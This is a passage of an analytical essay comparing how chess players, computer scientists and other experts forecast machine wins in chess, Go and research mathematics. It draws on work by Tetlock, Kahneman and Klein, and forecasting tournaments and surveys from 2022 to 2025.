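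Hsu was arguing for an almost "knowledge-free" machine, so he had a reason to stress the experts' failures. Joel Benjamin's later work on Deep Blue suggests that with enough practice a grandmaster could learn what a machine needed, but forecasters like Smyslov and Mednis had no such practice.

### Overrating human play

Alex López-Ortiz, a computer scientist, predicted that Kasparov would not lose to a machine in the twentieth century if he could study its games against other grandmasters. He thought the Deep Blue team might beat the champion on those terms between 2000 and 2010. He had also written that a computer should beat the champion by 2022 if human play did not improve much.

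After the 1997 match he went back over his reasoning. The many books he had read analyzing grandmaster games had given him the impression that blunders were rare and that nearly all errors at that level were deep. Computer checks of such games showed that simple mistakes were more common than he had expected. He had also failed to allow for how much harder the design teams would work as they got close to beating the champion.

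Masters had similar surprises. Kramnik recalls that programs in the 1990s, though still fairly weak, embarrassed grandmasters, including Kasparov, by catching blunders in their analysis. Smyslov's 2004 concession also came after a computer checked one of his games. Someone who thinks champions rarely make mistakes will expect a machine to need almost perfect play to beat one.

Chess ratings already reflect blunders because they come from game results, including games lost through simple mistakes. A forecaster could compare Kasparov's rating with Deep Thought's without knowing how close to perfect either player was.

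Overrating the champion also shifts the predicted date too little to explain the error. If machines gain 41 points a year, a forecaster who overrates the champion by 100 points will predict a date about two and a half years too late. To be sixteen years too late for this reason alone, Larsen would have had to overrate Kasparov by about 650 points, the entire distance from an ordinary master to Kasparov. Larsen was one of the strongest players of his time, so a misjudgment that large is hardly believable.

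López-Ortiz's own error was also smaller than it looks. The forecast applied only if the human player could study the machine's games, and Kasparov had no games by the new machine to study in 1997. López-Ortiz later pointed out that Kramnik had been able to study Deep Fritz before their first match, which ended in a draw. Kramnik lost to a later version in 2006, within the predicted range of 2000 to 2010.

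### Weaknesses and the rate of improvement

The 1991 panel included two computer scientists from the University of Alberta who made very different forecasts. Schaeffer believed that conventional methods would be inadequate to beat the world champion in a match "for a long time to come". He argued that it was still very easy to set up a position that a computer could not interpret, even if it ran a thousand times faster. Tony Marsland based his forecast on expected advances in computer speed and memory. He thought the champion would lose an informal game to a computer within ten years and a twelve-game match within twenty-five.

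Kasparov lost a quick game three years after these forecasts and a six-game match after six. Marsland was right about both, except for the length of the match, although he had allowed a generous twenty-five years. Schaeffer gave no date, but six years is not long. Both men knew chess programs well, but Schaeffer reasoned from what the programs couldn't do and Marsland from how fast computers were improving.

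Schaeffer was probably right that there were positions the machine handled badly. But a player has to reach such a position against an opponent who is also choosing moves, rather than set it up at will. Kasparov managed this in the last game of the 1996 match and the first game of the 1997 match, but he couldn't do it again in the next five games. To forecast the match, Schaeffer needed to know how often a champion could reach these positions, and he could infer very little about that from their existence.

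Knowledge of a machine's weaknesses also goes out of date. Levy won in 1978 with plans too long for Chess 4.7 to calculate. He later told the Computer History Museum that the second game of the 1997 match required the kind of long-range planning that programs could never do when he played them. He added that the top grandmasters and many computer chess experts had not believed a program could plan so well.

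Knowing a program's weaknesses is more useful for short forecasts than for long ones. It gave Levy good reason to expect to win in 1978 and 1984, when the programs were well below his level and the deadlines were close. Mednis and Hyatt, who gave late dates, did consider the rate of improvement, but they expected it to fall by too much or too soon.

Computer scientists also made this mistake. Hyatt and Schaeffer had both written strong chess programs, which may even have made them more pessimistic, because programmers spend much of their working day looking at what their programs get wrong.

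### Learning from failed forecasts

Levy knew grandmasters who had visited IBM, and he had heard before the 1997 match that the team was putting a lot more chess knowledge into the machine. He still didn't think it could improve enough in a year and a quarter, and he blamed earlier forecasts for conditioning him to doubt it.

For the 1997 match, though, his doubts would have been reasonable even if he had never heard a failed forecast. He rated the 1996 machine 150 to 200 points below Kasparov. If it improved by 41 points a year, it would gain about 50 points before the rematch and still be at least 100 points behind. If 40 per cent of games are draws, a player 100 points behind has about an 11 per cent chance of winning a six-game match.

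Distrust of earlier forecasts probably did more damage to predictions made further ahead. López-Ortiz noted that 2022, his outer date, would come seventy years after people first predicted a machine champion "sometime in the next decade". A listener in 1989 could have quantified this distrust. Simon and Newell had said ten years, and 32 had already passed, so such forecasts seemed to be at least 3.2 times too short. In Edmonton, Hsu predicted a machine champion in five years. Multiplying that by 3.2 gives sixteen years, or 2005, and Levy's answer of 2014 amounts to multiplying it by five, but the machine needed only eight years.

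Such a correction treats all optimistic forecasts as equally unreliable. In 1957 Simon and Newell had seen programs that could barely play, while in 1989 Hsu had a machine that had beaten a grandmaster. Because the older forecast had failed, there was good reason to ask what the new one was based on. Levy could have answered unusually well, since he had drawn a trend line through the machines' results himself.

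Failed forecasts don't explain the earliest scepticism. When Smyslov said "never" in 1963, Simon and Newell's forecast still had four years to run. Failed forecasts also didn't make everyone cautious. McCarthy lost his own bet in 1978, and his 1989 forecast was still too early.

### Pride, livelihood and ambition

Kasparov had money at stake as well as his title. According to Hoekenga, the winner of the 1997 match was to receive $700,000 and the loser $400,000.

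However, there is some evidence that his confidence was sincere. Newborn recalled, while interviewing Levy, that the 1996 purse of $500,000 was split into $400,000 for the winner and $100,000 for the loser, and that Kasparov had first asked for the winner to take everything. Levy couldn't remember whether he had. Leaving aside a drawn match, let p be Kasparov's chance of winning. The split would pay him, on average,

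$400,000p + $100,000(1 − p) = $100,000 + $300,000p

and winner-take-all would pay him $500,000p. Winner-take-all is better for him only if p is above one half, and someone who dislikes risk would want p to be higher still. If Newborn remembered correctly, Kasparov was willing to bet on himself in a private negotiation, where there was no audience to impress.

Some computer scientists had an interest in predicting early dates, while others had an interest in predicting later ones. The Deep Thought team predicted the success of its own machine, and Michie bet on a program that he planned to help develop. But Schaeffer wanted researchers to find better ways of giving programs knowledge, and his forecast that existing methods would fall short supported his case. Levinson, who expected Kasparov to win in 1997, was developing Morph, a program that looked only one ply ahead and learned patterns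 from its own games. Schaeffer and Levinson may have chosen their research because they already doubted brute force. Self-interest is hard to test with these examples because one can find a motive for almost any forecast afterwards.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied expert forecasts since the 1980s, tested for this kind of bias with Karvetski and other colleagues in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They suspected that specialists in nuclear proliferation would exaggerate its danger, because a greater danger would make their field look more important. The specialists did overestimate the danger, but by less than the other forecasters. All the forecasters were anonymous and had no match to promote, so the result is weak evidence about a champion speaking to journalists. It is still evidence against assuming that experts'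 interests always make them less accurate.

### Levy, Botvinnik and Berliner

If chess players erred because they didn't understand computing, players who did understand it should have made better forecasts. The table covers post-1970 forecasts of when a machine would beat the world champion. In it, "never" counts as the largest possible error.

| Group | Forecasts | "Never" | Median size of error |
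|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 12 | 1 | 3½ years |
| Dual experts | 7 | 1 | about 5 years |
| Chess players | 4 | 2 | more than 16 years |

The dual experts were much more accurate than the chess players, so ignorance of computing may explain part of the players' error. But they were slightly less accurate than the computer scientists, so there is no sign that mastery of chess improved the forecasts of people who already knew computing. The groups are very small, and Levy made four of the seven forecasts by dual experts.

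Botvinnik isn't in the table because he never gave a firm date. He was right about the outcome but wrong about the method. He had worked on PIONEER for decades, so unfamiliarity with computers alone can't explain his mistake. He may have had too much faith in the kind of thinking that had made him world champion.

Berliner and Levy both knew chess and computing well, but Berliner's best guesses were all too early and Levy's answer in Edmonton was far too late. Berliner made his last forecasts within a few months of Levy's answer, yet the dates they predicted were more than twenty years apart.

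Levy's own forecasts differed almost as much. In 1986 he extended a trend line to reach 1994 or 1997, but in 1989 he gave 2014 as his opinion. Deep Thought had beaten Larsen in the meantime, which was a reason to expect a machine champion sooner. Levy's knowledge of chess and computing had not declined in those three years, so the change suggests that his method mattered more than his expertise. He is only one person, but comparing him with himself avoids the differences in knowledge and temperament that complicate comparisons between people.

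### What research on expertise suggests

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that how well experts perform depends on the task as well as the person. Kahneman and Klein report that Shanteau found real expertise in chess masters, astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges, among others, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts.

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, and Klein had studied firefighters whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

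Playing chess provides both useful cues and practice with clear feedback. By one estimate, a master needs about 10,000 hours to acquire the skill, and every game ends in a definite result. Forecasting the first machine champion offered no such practice. The event could happen only once, and Simon and Newell had to wait ten years to find out that their forecast was wrong. The machines' ratings were one useful cue, but masters didn't learn to read rating trends by playing chess.

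Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at only some of their tasks. They warn that success at the familiar tasks can make people overconfident about the rest, and that a person can't reliably tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one by how confident it feels. A grandmaster was skilled at judging a program's last move but not at forecasting machine chess in the year 2000, and may have felt equally certain about both. This argument applies to a one-time event because it is about what people have had a chance to learn.

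Kahneman and Klein's statistical evidence is harder to apply to chess. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. In another study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from the results of a personality test. A statistical model of each clinician's judgments was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it applied the same rules every time.

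Levy's trend line beat his own opinion in a similar way. But the model of the clinicians drew on 861 patients, while there was only one world title for a machine to win. Kahneman and Klein also say that a formula needs many similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Nobody in 1986 could be sure that machines would keep improving at the same rate, so the line's success is weaker evidence than the clinical studies.

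Tetlock's best-known study, published in 2005, is closer to the chess forecasts because it was about future events. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, describe how about 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that predicted more of the same. Experts who drew on many ideas and expressed doubt did better than those who relied on one big idea. A few quotations are not enough to place Smyslov and Kasparov in the second group, even though both argued from human imagination.

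Kahneman and Klein concluded from the 2005 study that long-term political forecasting is impossible. The later study by Tetlock and colleagues is more encouraging. Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged how likely various borders were to change.

The study measures accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is not a significant difference. These figures are rough because the first group had only four nuclear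 specialists and the second had eleven.

The strength of chess machines was probably more like nuclear proliferation than like border changes, because it grew gradually and for reasons that specialists understood. This suggests that the right expertise could have helped even many years ahead. But the relevant expertise was in how machines got stronger, and chess masters had no special knowledge of that. Tetlock's scores have no equivalent in chess, because he could average over many countries, while the chess forecasters were predicting one event and rarely gave probabilities.

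*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 forecasts of when AI would match human abilities. It reported that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, with 21 of 62 expert forecasts and 13 of 33 non-expert ones putting the event 16 to 25 years away. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that this comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert, and Kurzweil and Moravec each had forecasts in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

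Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by type of forecaster. Among researchers trying to build general-purpose AI, 54 per cent of forecasts were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8 per cent were for more than 75 years. The figures were 27 and 23 per cent for other AI researchers, and 13 and 50 per cent for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The data are sparse, and they show which groups were more optimistic, not which were more accurate.

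Part of this difference may come from who chooses to do the work, since people who expect a project to succeed soon are more likely to join it. The same could be true of chess. Someone who thought in 1970 that no machine would ever beat the world champion had little reason to spend years writing chess programs. Programmers might therefore have been more optimistic than chess players even if writing programs taught them nothing about when a machine would win.

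## Have later experts and AI researchers split the same way?

In Go and mathematics, people who worked on AI again tended to expect machines to succeed sooner than others did. Unlike in chess, most forecasters in both groups predicted success later than it came. There is also less evidence, because few Go players or mathematicians gave a date in advance.

### Go

Go is an East Asian board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol 4–1. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called Lee the best player of the previous decade.

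Rémi Coulom wrote the strongest Go program before AlphaGo. In 2014, when programs still needed a handicap of extra stones to compete with top professionals, an interviewer asked him when a machine would win without one. He answered "maybe ten years", but said he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 on equal terms in October 2015 and Lee five months later, so Coulom's estimate was eight or nine years too late. His ten years was about five times as long as AlphaGo took to beat Lee, the same ratio as in Larsen's 1993 forecast about chess.

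Other people in AI seem to have agreed with Coulom. CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* reports that the field had not expected such progress for about another ten years, and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* mentions forecasts of at least a decade for the first win over a professional. Both articles appeared after Fan Hui's defeat, when people already knew the result was a surprise, so Coulom's 2014 answer is better evidence because he gave it before the match. Angela Guess quotes him as saying "It happened faster than I thought" in reaction to the news.

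David Levy was further off. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, written a month before the match with Lee, he admits he had been telling people that a Go program would reach world champion level in about 2035, which was nineteen years too late. One of his reasons was that Go has far more possible moves than chess. After each player has moved once, there are 129,960 possible sequences in Go and 400 in chess. He also thought strong Go players couldn't explain their judgments. They would say that one side's stones had "better shape" but couldn't define this for a programmer.

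AlphaGo avoided this problem by learning from a huge number of positions in strong players' games and the moves they had chosen, so nobody had to put "shape" into words. Levy was right that the knowledge was hard to extract by asking, but he had assumed there was no other way to get it. He had made a similar mistake in the 1970s, when he thought a program could play an endgame only by searching.

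Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, predicted when a machine would win at Go much better than he predicted how. In 2007 he said it might happen in about ten years, which was only a year too late. He expected the machine to use alpha-beta search, as chess programs did. He doubted that Monte Carlo methods, which judge a position by sampling many possible continuations, would play a significant role, but AlphaGo used them.

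The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016) reports that in February Lee predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He lost 4–1. Under the Elo formula, expecting to win 4–1 meant rating himself about 240 points above AlphaGo, and he performed about 240 points below it. He had therefore underrated the program by roughly 480 points, compared with about 180 for the experts who expected Kasparov to win 4–2 in 1997. Five games are too few for a precise figure, but the error was clearly large.

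On the eve of the match, Lee Sedol was still confident because he thought it was hard for AI to match human intuition "yet", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. But after hearing how AlphaGo worked, he thought it might have acquired some intuition, and he no longer expected to win every game. In February, Youkyung Lee's *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016) had reported that Lee Sedol was not so sure he could still win a year later. Smyslov and Kasparov had also based their forecasts on human intuition or imagination, but they had treated it as a permanent barrier. Lee Sedol's forecast of when a machine would overtake him was probably only a year or so too late.

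This doesn't show that Go players forecast better than Go programmers, because Lee had already seen AlphaGo beat a professional, while Coulom had answered two years earlier without that evidence. Lee was also a single player talking about his own match. All of these forecasts put the machine's win too late, whereas the AI researchers who first predicted a computer chess champion expected one decades too early.

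### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a much larger test in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The others were "superforecasters", people whose predictions in earlier contests had been unusually accurate. The participants exchanged arguments for four months and gave their last forecasts by the end of October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released.

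The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of the 172 questions that now have known answers. Four of them were about AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
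| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. Treated as a yes-or-no forecast for July 2025, the olympiad question gives the specialists a Brier score of (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters 0.95 (lower is better). A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Neither group's forecast would have been much use to someone planning for 2025.

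As in chess, the people closest to the technology expected faster progress. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that, across the tournament, AI specialists generally gave somewhat earlier dates for AI benchmarks than other participants did.

The climate questions suggest that the specialists' advantage on AI may have come from expecting their own field to advance quickly, rather than from understanding it better. Climate specialists were also more optimistic than superforecasters about technology in their own field, but their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the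 superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. AI progressed even faster than the AI specialists expected, so their optimism made them more accurate.

Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, just as Levy's opinion in 1989 had done no better than his own trend line. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so the success of these rules is weak evidence about forecasting AI benchmarks, which changed rapidly.

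The tournament compared AI specialists with skilled generalists. It had no separate group of mathematicians or olympiad coaches, so it can't show whether people who knew olympiad mathematics well would have been more sceptical than either group.

### Research mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean,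 a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On 21 November independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had accepted it.

Two statements from 2025 recall the old disagreement over chess. In January Hassabis said DeepMind was close to solving one of the Millennium problems and the result would come "in the next year or year and a half". In June Martin Bridson, the Clay institute's president, said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of them, according to Mind Curiosities' *What's next for AI and math*.

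Hassabis's deadline passed in July 2026, two months before OpenAI released its solution. If a solution by any company counts, he was slightly too early. But he was presumably talking about DeepMind's own project, which others later identified as an attempt on Navier–Stokes. Bridson gave no date, so his error can't be measured in years, but few people would describe fifteen months as very far away.

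Skuse's *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, mocking the idea that, after doing well at the 2024 olympiad, AI systems would be "getting PhDs in 2025 and proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026". The 2026 date for the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be right. Buzzard called himself only "slightly sceptical" about how far the technology would go, so it would be unfair to count his remark as a forecast of "never".

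A mathematician in a 2025 forecasting survey was deeply sceptical that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) quotes this as an example of the reasoning behind low forecasts. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave AI models a week to solve ten research-level questions, which mathematicians had chosen so that the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

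Not all mathematicians were sceptical, just as not all chess masters had been in 1963. Maia Fraser, who works in both pure mathematics and machine learning, told Skuse that machines would quite likely be able to do most of the theorem-proving that pure mathematicians do. When Live Science asked leading mathematicians, some doubted AI's abilities in the short term, but most thought it was developing frighteningly fast. These opinions are about the direction of progress and can't be turned into an average forecast date for the profession.

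### Forecasts that depend on the fine print

The survey that Murphy and colleagues describe ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 and asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts' median forecast was 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040.

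The forecast of 10 per cent by 2027 was not necessarily too low, even though OpenAI's solution came only a year after the survey. The question counted a problem as solved only once the Clay institute had recognized the solution. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Someone therefore had to publish a solution by the end of 2025 for the problem to count by the end of 2027. A forecaster who knew this could have expected a proof in 2026 and still given a probability near zero.

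In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the survey, gives 2 per cent for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040. His 2027 figure is lower than the median expert's, although he expected faster progress. Scoring the 2027 answers as forecasts about mathematics would therefore make some people who expected faster progress appear to expect slower progress.

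The 2030 question is still open. Alpöge released computer code without a conventional paper, so the two-year wait had not begun when he announced the proof. If a journal published it at the start of 2027, the institute could recognize it in 2029. The institute had already recognized a solution to one problem, the Poincaré conjecture, after a gap of seven years. A similar delay would last until 2034.

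The forecasting site Metaculus set even stricter conditions in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which asks when an AI "operating independently" will solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median of 17 forecasters was December 2035. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. His proof meets neither condition, so it doesn't show that the median was nine years too late.

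### Do the professions still disagree?

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. The experts' median probability of a Millennium solution by 2030 was 20.4 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 20.5 per cent. Forecasts varied much more between individuals than between professions. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 50 per cent, and another quarter gave 10 per cent or less.

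The panel is a weak test of the chess pattern because it had no separate category for mathematicians. It also recruited prominent people whom governments would consult about AI, so its economists probably followed AI more closely than most economists do. The Edmonton poll had the same weakness. In 2025 there was a clearer division between the panel and the heads of the leading AI companies, who expected much faster progress than the median expert.

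*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) compared the views of several kinds of expert on whether and when computers might have experiences. On a question about timing, the median answer was 50 per cent among specialists in AI research and policy and 35 per cent among philosophers, scientists and social scientists. The groups differed in the same direction as in chess, but nobody can yet say which was closer.

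The only predictions in the survey that could be checked were people's guesses about their own group's answers. The AI specialists considerably overestimated their colleagues' scepticism, guessing on average that their group's median would be 32 per cent, which was 18 points too low. The philosophers and scientists guessed 33.2 per cent for their group, which was off by less than two points.
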